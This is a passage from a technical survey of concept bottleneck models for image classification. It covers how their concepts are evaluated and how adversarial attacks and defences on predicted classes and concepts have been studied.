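Accuracy is misleading when a concept is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 bird photographs show a red crown. A predictor that always answers "absent" has an accuracy of 97%. Another predictor finds 24 of the 30 crowns and raises 40 false alarms, so its accuracy is lower, at 95.4%, even though the first predictor finds no crowns at all.

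*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that detects signs of pain in the faces of sheep. Most of the sheep were not in pain, so a constant predictor, which always gives the most common answer, had a concept accuracy of 0.869, higher than the model's 0.801. The model did better on balanced recall, which gives rare and common states equal weight, scoring 0.563 against the constant predictor's 0.429. Concept accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a constant predictor.

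*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses the AUC instead, averaged over the concepts. The AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking, however rare the concept is. The AUC also works for models whose scores are similarities rather than probabilities. However, it ignores the cut-off used to decide whether a concept is present. If every red-crowned bird scores 0.2 and every other bird 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 would miss every red crown.

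Concept accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per concept or per image. A model that gets each of 112 concepts right 97% of the time would get all 112 right on only about 3% of images if its errors were independent.

### Impurity and leakage scores

A concept's score can be accurate and still carry information about other concepts. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) calls this impurity and proposes two measures of it. Both need the concept scores and the true concept labels, but not the class labels.

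The **oracle impurity score** (OIS) allows for the fact that true concepts are often related. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small network learns to predict the true value of j from the score for i, and the AUC goes into a table. A second table holds the AUCs for predicting j from the true label of i. The score is

OIS = (2 / k) · ‖first table − second table‖,

where k is the number of concepts and the double bars mean squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the root. A score of 0 means that each concept score reveals exactly what its label would, and 1 is the worst possible result.

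Here is an invented case with two unrelated concepts:

| Predicted from | AUC for striped wing | AUC for curved beak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True label, striped wing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score, striped wing | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| True label, curved beak | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score, curved beak | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The differences are −0.05, 0.3, 0 and −0.1, which gives an OIS of 0.32. Most of it comes from the 0.3, because the wing score contains a good deal of information about the beak. Without that leak the OIS would still be 0.11, since it also rises when scores predict their own concept imperfectly. A moderate OIS can therefore result from either leakage or inaccurate concept scores.

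The **niche impurity score** (NIS) measures information about a concept that is spread over several scores. For each concept, it discards the scores whose correlation with that concept exceeds a cut-off, trains a small network to predict the concept from the rest, and records the AUC. The NIS is the average AUC over all concepts and over cut-offs from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means that the remaining scores predict the concept no better than chance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

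Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the oracle impurity score (OIS) and the niche impurity score (NIS) on artificial scores for five related concepts. In the pure version, each concept's score was a random number from 0.95 to 1 if the concept was present and from 0 to 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so each score also encoded those concepts. Concept accuracy was perfect in both versions. From the pure to the impure version, the OIS rose from 4.7% to 22.6% and the NIS from 66% to 72%, while three of four older measures from a neighbouring field showed no significant difference.

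The OIS and NIS also detected a shortcut that concept accuracy did not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one model on synthetic shapes and another on the same shapes with a background colour that matched the class 75% of the time. On images without the coloured backgrounds, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the second was much worse at predicting the class. The second model's impurity scores were significantly higher, probably because its concept scores also encoded the background. In another test on the shapes, correcting randomly chosen concepts helped a model with low impurity but sharply reduced the accuracy of one with high impurity.

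The NIS has weaknesses that the OIS avoids. It doesn't subtract what the true labels would reveal, so real relations between concepts raise it, which would explain why the pure scores above gave 66% rather than 50%. A concept's own score also stays in the calculation whenever its correlation with the label is below the cut-off, so an inaccurate predictor can raise the NIS. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that in its comparisons the NIS tended to be lower for models that leaked more. Both scores are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

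Neither score shows whether a concept predictor uses the right part of the image. Raman and colleagues computed both for their networks on synthetic shapes, where changes elsewhere in the image could push a concept's predicted value most of the way from 0 to 1. Both scores still showed no impurity at any network depth. They are computed only on ordinary images, where the predictions were correct.

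To measure information about the class rather than about other concepts, *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(score i; class) − I(true concept i; class)] / H(class)),

averaged over the concepts. I is again mutual information, and H is the total uncertainty about the class. In the cat and dog example, the leakage of the fur score is 1, the maximum. The formula treats each concept separately, so it can miss information that appears only when the head combines several scores. *Measuring What Matters* adds a version for pairs, which measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than their true values do. It was 0.012 for an ordinary CBM, 0.024 for concept embeddings and 0.041 for ProbCBM, the same order as for class leakage.

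*CBM-Bench* also defines a purity score, which is higher when the best-matching predictor for each true concept matches it much better than the second-best does. The score penalises even perfect predictors when two concepts nearly always occur together, such as a yellow body and a yellow crown, because each predictor matches both labels well.

### Completeness

People who extract concepts from a trained network want to know whether the concepts account for what the network does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, train a small network to turn the concept scores back into features, pass those features to the original head and measure the accuracy:

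completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance).

Suppose the original network is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes, where chance accuracy is 10%. Concepts that allow 74% accuracy then have a completeness of (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8. The calculation needs class labels but no concept labels.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and the class depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. With ten concepts, any nine of them predict the class no better than chance, so their completeness is 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1.

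A high completeness score doesn't mean people can understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues say that a complete set of incoherent concepts may be a sign that the network relies on something hard to explain. The formula also compares accuracies rather than individual predictions. If the network and its concept-based reconstruction are each right on 90% of images but wrong on different ones, completeness is 1 even though the concepts fail to reproduce many of the network's decisions.

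Kůr and colleagues avoid the second problem by comparing the reconstruction with the network's own outputs. They treat concept extraction as an encoder, which turns features into concept scores, and a decoder, which rebuilds the features. Three errors, each a root-mean-square average over the images, then satisfy

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and the rebuilt features. The fidelity error is the difference between the network's outputs on these two sets of features. The completeness error is the smallest difference any head could achieve using only the concept scores. L is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a change in the features. For a single linear class score, L is the length of the weight vector.

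The earlier matrix factorisation example had features (4, 5) and class weights 1 and 0.5, so L is about 1.12. Suppose a decoder rebuilds the features as (4.2, 4.6). The distance between the original and rebuilt features is about 0.45, so the class score can be off by at most 1.12 × 0.45, or about 0.5. Both versions give a score of 6.5 because the errors in the two features cancel out.

The guarantee was loose in practice too. On a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Kůr and colleagues tried five ways of extracting 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound when they extracted concepts just before the final layer, and about a tenth one stage earlier. A small reconstruction error is therefore good evidence of completeness, but a large one doesn't prove the concepts are incomplete. Kůr and colleagues add that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate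 evaluation.

### Random words and the number of effective concepts

High class accuracy may not show that a concept bottleneck model has good concepts, though builders have often taken it as a sign of them because the concepts account for the prediction by design. According to Srivastava and colleagues, *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) found that randomly chosen concepts give nearly the same accuracy as carefully chosen ones once there are enough of them. They also cite Roth and colleagues, who found that CLIP classified images about as well with random words and characters as with real descriptions.

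A classifier can reach high accuracy with only a few random concepts. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), 64 random concepts were enough for about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper's proposed model, which splits the decision into a tree with its own concepts at each branch, reached 75% with the same number, and this is the better result because accuracy should be low when the concepts are random.

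Srivastava and colleagues proposed to limit how many concepts the head may use. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is

NEC = number of nonzero weights in the head / number of classes.

The hawk and crane model has weights (2, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2), so its NEC is 4 / 2 = 2. The measure needs only the head's weights. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts.

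At that limit, random concepts usually do much worse than real ones:

| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

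The last row is an exception. Random concepts came within 2.4 points of VLG-CBM there, averaged over six NEC limits from 5 to 30. That backbone's features may separate the species so well that a few random combinations are enough. Reports of accuracy at NEC 5 should therefore include the random-concept result from the same backbone.

Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) also makes explanations more faithful. Many models use dozens of concepts per class but show the user only the top five. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class on CUB. This changed 49% of predictions for the label-free model and 81% for LaBo, but only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5. For the first two models, a list of five concepts therefore often leaves out some that determine the prediction.

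However, a low NEC doesn't rule out leakage. The head in the cat and dog example uses one concept per class, so its NEC is 1, but all its information about the class is leaked. The measure also heavily penalizes models with a dense head, where every class uses every concept, because they can meet the limit of five concepts per class only by having five concepts in total. One such model's accuracy fell to 3.6% on CUB.

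A nonzero weight also doesn't prove that the concept matters. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, point out that noise and correlations between concepts can produce large weights too. Their test gives each concept a decoy, a column of made-up scores with the same correlations as the real ones but generated without looking at the class. A linear model then learns from both, and a concept counts as important only if its weight is clearly larger than its decoy's. The method keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of

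unimportant concepts selected / all concepts selected,

below a chosen level. If it selects 20 concepts and 4 of them are unimportant, the share is 20%. With standard training, the test selected more than 80% of all concepts, because nearly every concept had at least a slight relation to the class. Xu and colleagues therefore also penalise the weights during training, so that fewer concepts matter in the first place.

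### Overlap with annotated parts

Pham and colleagues use four measures to check where a concept is located in an image. Each needs a dataset with outlines of object parts and an attribution map, which gives every pixel a value A for how much it contributed to the concept. The pixels with a positive value form the concept's mask.

- **Part IoU** (intersection over union) is the number of pixels in both the mask and the part, divided by the number in either. It treats strong and weak pixels alike.
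- **Local coverage** takes the strength into account: (A inside the part + pixels in both) / (total A + pixels in the part).
- **Global coverage** is the share of the attribution, over all the model's concepts together, that falls on any annotated part. A second version uses the box around the whole object, because part outlines are often incomplete.
- **Entropy-based pureness** is −Σ Oₖ log Oₖ, where Oₖ is the share of the concept's attribution that falls on part k. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

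In a toy image, a wheel takes up 8 pixels, 4 of tyre and 4 of rim. A "wheel" concept has an attribution of 0.9 on each of 3 tyre pixels and 3 rim pixels, and 0.3 on each of 2 road pixels. The total attribution is 6, of which 5.4 is on the wheel.

If the annotators outlined the wheel as one part, 6 pixels are in both the mask and the part, and 10 are in at least one of them, so the IoU is 6 / 10 = 0.60. Local coverage is (5.4 + 6) / (6 + 8) = 0.81. If this is the model's only concept, global coverage is 5.4 / 6 = 0.90. Pureness is −0.9 × log 0.9 = 0.09, which is close to perfect.

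If the annotators had outlined the rim and the tyre separately, each part would receive a share of 0.45 and pureness would worsen to 0.72, even though the concept would be the same. The table adds two other concepts for comparison.

| Concept | Annotated parts | IoU | Local coverage | Global coverage | Pureness (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the wheel | wheel | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
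| Most of the wheel | rim and tyre | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| One pixel of the wheel | wheel | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Road only | wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The IoU and local coverage in the second row are the same for the rim and the tyre.)

Pham and colleagues use the example of rim and tyre to argue for caution with pureness. They have an interest in discounting this measure, since their own model came first on the others but not on this one, but the arithmetic supports their argument. The last two rows show a worse problem. The formula gives a perfect pureness score to a concept that marks one pixel, and also to one that lies entirely on the road, because the latter does not overlap any part.

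This may help to explain why, of the ten methods they compared, the prototype model PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 backbone had the best pureness (0.33) but the lowest IoU (0.06). Its concepts rarely spread over several annotated parts, but they also covered little of any one part. Pureness is therefore useful only alongside IoU or coverage.

All four measures also depend on the method that produces the attribution maps, so a poor map can make a good concept look badly placed. A separate measure by Pham and colleagues, 3D consistency, maps the attribution onto a 3D model of the object, so it can distinguish a front wheel from a back wheel.

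### Consistency and stability of prototypes

A single photograph can't show whether a prototype matches the same part every time. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measure this with the 15 body parts whose locations CUB records. They place a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the prototype's best match and list the parts inside it. They repeat this for every test image of the prototype's class and call the prototype consistent if at least one part is in the box in 80% or more of the images. Then

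consistency = consistent prototypes / all prototypes.

A prototype is consistent if its box contains the crown in 9 of 10 photographs, but not if it contains the crown in 7 and the belly in 3.

The stability score compares each image with a copy to which the tester has added noise:

stability = share of images for which the list of parts in the box stays the same, averaged over the prototypes.

The published scores use random noise. Huang and colleagues also tested adversarial noise computed to disturb the prototype's match, and report that the results agreed with those for random noise.

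| Model on CUB, five backbones | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 15–32% | 54–60% | 78–80% |
| TesNet | 47–63% | 58–68% | 81–85% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 57–72% | 64–72% | 83–87% |

By this measure, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes do not consistently match the same part, although the ProtoPNet paper reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally share one meaning. Huang and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to judging prototypes by a few chosen images.

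They also found that more accurate prototype models usually have higher consistency and stability, which they present as good news for builders who want both. The relation is loose, though. A combination of five ProtoTrees, another kind of prototype model, had 87.2% accuracy and 17% consistency, while a single copy of Huang and colleagues' model had 87.1% accuracy and 57% consistency. This fits the result from *OPAL*, where removing two mechanisms greatly reduced consistency without affecting accuracy.

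The consistency score can be too lenient because the box can hold several neighbouring parts, so a prototype that shifts between the beak and the crown may still count as consistent. It can also be too strict. If a part isn't visible in more than a fifth of the photographs, a prototype for that part can't reach 80% even if it is otherwise always correct. The stability score is too strict about small movements, because a shift of a few pixels counts as a failure if it pushes one part over the edge of the box.

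### Judgements by people and by other models

Part labels exist for few datasets and don't cover colours or textures, so some researchers ask people to judge concepts instead. Wittenmayer and colleagues had five paid raters score each of about 1,000 concepts from 1 ("not consistent") to 5 ("completely consistent"), and report that the raters found their model's concepts highly consistent. They also used the C²-score, which measures the consistency of a concept's attributions without human labels. Their model scored 0.465 on ImageNet, against 0.298 for PatchSAE, another autoencoder that works on patches.

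The test of ACE showed that people can recognise that patches belong together without agreeing on what they have in common. A high consistency rating is therefore weak evidence that a concept's name is right. Huang and colleagues also object that such studies are laborious and subjective.

A vision-language model can do the judging more cheaply, but its ratings can conflict with the other measures. On car photographs, GPT-4o rated VLG-CBM above the model by Jeon and colleagues, which localised concepts better. The two results measure different things, since a concept that names a tail colour can be correctly located on a bird's tail even if the tail is another colour. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it judges, particularly if both learned from similar captions.

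### What the measures need and which images they use

| Measure | What it needs besides the model | Images in the main tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept accuracy, AUC | concept labels | clean |
| OIS, NIS | concept labels | clean |
| Class leakage | concept and class labels | clean |
| Completeness (Yeh and colleagues) | class labels | clean |
| Completeness error (Kůr and colleagues) | the original network's outputs | clean |
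| NEC | nothing | none |
| IoU, coverage, pureness | outlines of parts, attribution maps | clean |
| Prototype consistency | locations of parts | clean |
| Prototype stability | locations of parts | clean and noisy |

Stability is the only one of these measures defined by what happens when the image changes. The masking tests by Raman and colleagues also change the image, but they check which part of the image the model uses to predict a concept, not how well the prediction holds up when the image is damaged. Robustness tests use other measures, such as how often an attack changes the predicted class.

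A tester could compute concept accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs with the same formula. Occlusion is harder to test because a concept's label may no longer be correct when the part it describes is hidden. Pham and colleagues argue that high global coverage should keep explanations stable under occlusion, because a model whose concepts cover the whole object can still use the parts that remain visible. This is plausible, but they measured coverage on images without added occlusion, so a high coverage score is only indirect evidence of stability.

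## Adversarial attacks on labels and on concepts, and defences against them

An attacker can change a concept-based classifier's predicted class, its concept scores, or both. Rasheed and colleagues attacked the class and found bottleneck models more robust than ordinary networks. Sinha and colleagues attacked the concepts and found that they could erase most concepts without changing the predicted class. These results are compatible because the changes in concept scores that flip the class often differ from those that mislead a reader.

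### Attacks on the class

Rasheed and colleagues compared a sequentially trained bottleneck model, a jointly trained one and an ordinary network. All three had the same layers, so only the training differed. They used CUB with its 112 concepts and Concept MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added concept labels. The digits are a weak test of what concepts do. Ten of the twelve original labels just state which digit it is, so the concept layer already contains the class. (The other two record curved and straight lines.)

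Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel in small steps in the direction that raises the model's error, up to the limit ε. On the digits, the three models were about equally accurate without an attack. Once ε passed 0.1, the sequential model was 2.15 points more accurate than the joint model and 3.67 points more accurate than the ordinary network.

On the birds, the ordinary network was more accurate on clean images and for ε between 0.0005 and 0.001. Above that the sequential model did better, and at ε = 0.005 it beat the joint model by 9.03 points and the ordinary network by 10.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.005 is just over one of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. At these settings the joint model was less than 2 points better than the ordinary network on either dataset, so having a concept layer mattered less than how the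 model learned it.

Rasheed and colleagues then adversarially trained all three models, and most of the bottleneck models' advantage disappeared. They also tested these models against C&W and DeepFool, attacks that search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

| Test | Most accurate on digits | Most accurate on birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, standard training, smallest ε | about equal | ordinary network |
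| PGD, standard training, larger ε | sequential | sequential |
| PGD, adversarial training | ordinary network, slightly | ordinary network, by about 9 points |
| C&W, adversarial training | joint, except at ε = 0.1 | ordinary network |
| DeepFool, adversarial training | ordinary network, then sequential above ε = 0.1 | ordinary network |

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that bottleneck models are inherently more robust, and their PGD results without adversarial training support this. But a developer who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training, and with it the ordinary network does better on the bird images. The researchers suggest that an ordinary network adapts better to attacked images because it is not tied to a fixed list of concepts.

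In another test, they added concepts, such as closed loops and points where lines cross, to the digits one at a time. With up to three added concepts, the joint model was about as vulnerable to attack as the ordinary network. Its robustness improved sharply with the fourth and then fluctuated. The sequential model's robustness also varied, but it was always higher than the ordinary network's. The choice of concepts seems to matter more than the number.

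### Do concepts filter out the attack?

Rasheed and colleagues explain the advantage with their gradient argument, which assumes that the concept predictor g filters out irrelevant variation. This assumption needs proof, but they infer it only from what g is meant to do. The concept loss rewards g for correct answers on the training photographs, even if g recognises a striped wing by a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice and an attacker can easily change.

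Nothing in a bottleneck model's design prevents it from being more vulnerable than an ordinary network. It would be more vulnerable if, for example, a tiny change to an image moved the ordinary network's features by 2 units and the bottleneck model's concept scores by 5, and both heads passed the change on in full. Measuring the gradients of two trained models would show which of the two is more vulnerable, at least to very small changes.

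The bird results don't fit the argument well either. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so the concept layer's advantage should be clearest at the smallest ε, but the ordinary network was ahead there. Part of that lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images, so a fairer test would compare how much each model's accuracy drops from its own clean-image accuracy.

Rasheed and colleagues also offer an argument from information theory. They measure the irrelevant information that the concepts remove as

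H(class | image, concepts) − H(class | image),

where H is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the things after the bar are known. However, the model computes its concept scores from the image, so anyone who has the image and the model can work out the scores too. The two terms are therefore equal, and the difference is zero for every concept layer, good or bad.

The advantage of sequential training may be real, but it needs a different explanation. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training can pass fragile features on to the head. This is plausible because the class loss shapes g only in joint training, where it can reward any pixel pattern that helps to identify the species.

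### Attacks on the concepts

Sinha and colleagues instead designed attacks that try to change the predicted concepts as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same and the change to each pixel within a limit. An erasure attack aims to lower the score of a concept that the model marks as present to below 0.5. An introduction attack aims to raise the scores of absent concepts above 0.5, and a confounding attack aims to do both at once.

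They took 500 random test images from each of three datasets and excluded those that the model had misclassified or for which it had got most of the concepts wrong. The X-ray concepts are graded rather than present or absent, so an attack on them counted as a success if it moved the value by more than 2. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the attacker erased when targeting them one at a time.

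| Model and attack | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint, erasure attack | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential, erasure attack | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, standard attack that ignores concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Introducing concepts was harder with the bird images. The attacker added about a third as many concepts as the image originally had, while at least 92% of the original ones remained. The confounding attack did more damage. Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap between the concept lists before and after this attack by dividing the number of concepts on both lists by the number on at least one. For the bird images, the overlap was 0.20 for the joint model and 0.23 for the sequential one. If both lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.20 means that only a third of the original concepts remained.

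Sequential training did somewhat better than joint training, as it had against attacks on the class. Sinha and colleagues argue that jointly trained concepts are more likely to have spurious links with the class, which makes them easier to manipulate. One exception was the confounding attack on the X-rays, which moved the sequential model's concepts by 1.06 on average, compared with 0.57 for the joint model.

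All these rates depend on how much the attacker may change the pixels. Doubling the limit raised the success rate of erasure on the joint bird model from 65% to 99%. The scale of the limits is unclear, because Sinha and colleagues clip pixel values to between 0 and 1 but give limits of 0.2 for the birds, 10 for the X-rays and 30 for the digits, which can't all be on that scale. If the bird limit is on that scale, it is 40 times the ε of 0.005 at which Rasheed and colleagues found their largest margins.

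The study also has no ordinary network for comparison, since an ordinary network has no concept scores to attack. So it is good evidence that the explanations are fragile, but it can't show whether the concept layer makes the predicted class more or less robust.

### The smallest change that flips the class

Sridhar gives a formula for how far the concept scores must move before a linear head changes its answer. Let m be the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, and let d be the list of differences between the two classes' weights. If an attacker changes the concept scores by δ, the margin becomes

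m + d · δ,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The rival draws level when d · δ = −m. Of all the changes with a given length, the one pointing exactly opposite to d lowers the margin fastest, by ‖d‖ for each unit of length. The smallest change that brings the rival level is therefore

δ = −(m / ‖d‖²) d, which has length m / ‖d‖.

With several rivals, one repeats the calculation for each and takes the shortest length.

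For the photograph of the hawk, the concept scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and the hawk leads the crane by 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The weight differences (3, 1, −2) have length √14, or 3.74. The smallest change that flips the class is therefore spread over all three concepts and has length 1.5 / 3.74 = 0.40. An attacker who changed only the beak score would have to lower it by 0.5.

The table compares this change with one that an attacker on the concepts might choose.

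| | Curved beak | Striped wing | Long tail | Hawk score | Crane score | Length of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | – |
| Smallest change for the class | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| Erasing beak and tail | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.78 |

In the second row the two classes are tied, and any further push makes the model predict "crane". No score has crossed 0.5, so a user still reads "curved beak, long tail". In the third row the model no longer reports either of those concepts, but it still predicts "hawk" by a comfortable margin. Losing the beak concept lowers the margin by 1.5, and losing the tail concept raises it by 1.2.

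Both studies can be right because they measured different attacks. Rasheed and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can push the concept scores towards another class, while Sinha and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can push them past 0.5 without changing the predicted class. With 112 concepts, the second attacker has many options, because a single concept usually contributes only a small part of the margin and small changes to the others can make up for it. *Interpretable but Fragile?* describes a similar trade-off, in which a concept layer makes a model more robust to one kind of adversarial perturbation but more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts.

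The distance of 0.40 is measured in concept scores, not in pixels. How much an attacker must change the image to shift the scores that far depends on the concept predictor g. If g is very sensitive, a tiny change might be enough.

In both studies the attacker alters only the image. An attacker who can tamper with the model poses a different threat and could, for example, plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's output. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that bottleneck models are harder to manipulate in this way than prototype networks, because training ties each concept to its label and people can compare a named concept with the image. This may be an advantage, but it is little evidence that bottleneck models resist small changes to pixels. The paper also suggests that concept embeddings and automatically generated concepts might make manipulating the model easier.

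### Moving the class boundary further away

If a short distance to the boundary makes the class easy to flip, one could train the model to keep that distance long. SPECTRA, the defence that Sridhar proposes, adds a term to the training loss,

−log(1 + ‖δ‖²),

where δ is the smallest change that flips the class. The term falls as the distance grows. Sridhar tested it on 15 of the 200 bird species with all 312 attributes as concepts. Some of the results were:

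| Weight of the extra term | Accuracy | Reported distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. No model in the table does both. The model with a distance of 4,249 is 10.6 points less accurate than the baseline, while the model Sridhar recommends is 2 points less accurate and has a distance of 14.30.

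The larger distances also can't be taken literally. Two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √312, or 17.7, so no attacker could move the scores by 4,249. Two correctly classified photographs of different species lie on opposite sides of the boundary between those species, so their distances from it add up to at most 17.7 and can't both exceed 8.8. That makes even 14.30 look too high for a typical photograph. A few extreme photographs don't explain the 4,249 either, because the reported distances match the harmonic mean (1 divided by the average of 1/distance), which depends mostly on the small values.

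One possible cause is the algorithm's default formula, which solves for a change that leaves all the losing classes exactly tied. This change is usually much larger than the attacker needs.

Training can also increase the distance without making the model any safer. Suppose all the weights in the hawk and crane head shrink to a hundredth of their size and the hawk score gets a constant bonus of 1. The margin is now 1.015 and the weight differences have length 0.0374, so the distance is 27, but two sets of three scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 1.73 apart. No change to the concept scores can fool this model, because it predicts "hawk" for every photograph whatever the scores are. The drop in accuracy at high settings would be consistent with a milder version of this.

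For attacks on pixels, Sridhar shows only two example photographs. PGD changed the baseline model's prediction on a black-footed albatross, and noise changed it on a sooty albatross, while SPECTRA's prediction stayed the same on both. Two photographs are far too few to estimate SPECTRA's accuracy under attack across a test set.

Sridhar relies instead on a theoretical link between concepts and pixels,

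length of pixel change ≥ length of concept change / L,

where L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change. The inequality is correct, but it guarantees little if L is large, as it may well be for a deep network. Sridhar also claims that a larger concept change always requires a larger pixel change, which does not follow. If one concept score moves by 10 for each unit of pixel change and another by 1, then moving the first score by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 0.05, while moving the second by only 0.1 takes 0.1.

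### Training on attacked images

Sinha and colleagues tried to make g itself less sensitive. Their defence, robust concept learning (RCL), is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. For each training image x, it builds a nearly identical copy x̃ on which the concept predictions are as wrong as possible, by repeating

x̃ ← x̃ + step × sign(gradient of the concept loss at x̃)

within a limit on the total change. The training loss is then a weighted sum of the usual class loss, the usual concept loss and the concept loss on x̃. (The paper's pseudocode has the class loss on x̃ as the third term instead, so it is unclear which one the experiments used.) In the version that resisted erasure best, called hybrid, only g learns during the first half of training, and both parts learn during the second.

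| Model, on birds | Concepts erased by attacker | Wrong species, clean images | Wrong concepts, clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 66% | 19% | 13% |
| Sequential | 56% | 24% | 7% |
| Hybrid without RCL | 59% | 21% | 11% |
| RCL, hybrid | 23% | 28% | 18% |

The protection is substantial, and it held up fairly well when the attacker could change the pixels twice as much. Erasure then succeeded on 31% of the concepts, compared with 99% for the joint model. On the X-rays, RCL cut the success rate of erasure to 1%.

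However, RCL makes the bird model worse on ordinary photographs. Its species error is 9 percentage points higher than the joint model's, and its concept error is more than twice the sequential model's. Someone who doesn't expect an attacker would be better off without it. The X-ray results are more favourable because the concept error falls from 0.58 to 0.53, although the grade error rises from 0.38 to 0.45.

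The attacks in the test also resemble those in training, since both follow the gradient in small steps. Adversarial training often protects less well against attacks unlike those it used, so the result against other attacks may be worse than the 23%.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed training on images that break a rule linking concepts to classes. A stop sign is red and octagonal, so a network that detects a red octagon but doesn't predict "stop sign" has contradicted itself. One can measure how badly an image breaks the rule by

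violation = min(red, octagonal, 1 − stop sign).

With concept scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a stop sign score of 0.7, the violation is 0.3. If an attacker lowers the stop sign score to 0.1 and leaves the concept scores unchanged, the violation rises to 0.8. A standard attack could also remove the "stop sign" label by making the network stop detecting red, but that would not break the rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe expected rule-breaking images to be especially useful for training because they expose faulty reasoning rather than just a wrong answer.

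Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a longer paper with the same main title. They used ordinary networks with linear probes for the concepts, so the results may not apply to bottleneck models. In one test they pasted a small coloured rectangle into each traffic sign image as a clue to its class, which can lead a network to rely on the rectangle instead of the sign. They then retrained the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed detections and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

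| Network | Clean images, PGD training | Clean images, rule training | PGD-attacked images, PGD training | PGD-attacked images, rule training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.794 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Vision transformer | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
| VGG-16 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

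Training on rule violations did slightly better than PGD training on clean images for three of the five networks, but it did worse against PGD attacks for all five, in two cases by more than 0.1. PGD training has an advantage in the attack test because its networks were trained on PGD images.

Most of the improvement on clean images came from adversarial training in general. Before retraining, the vision transformer scored 0.132. PGD training raised this to 0.926, and rule training to 0.939. As a control, Dankworth and colleagues trained on images changed to satisfy the rules better, which gave 0.925. The rules therefore seem to add only a little.

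Dankworth and colleagues also warn against judging a network by how often it satisfies the rules. A network that never detects red can't break the stop sign rule, even if it recognises stop signs only by the rectangle.

### Using spare concepts to correct or detect errors

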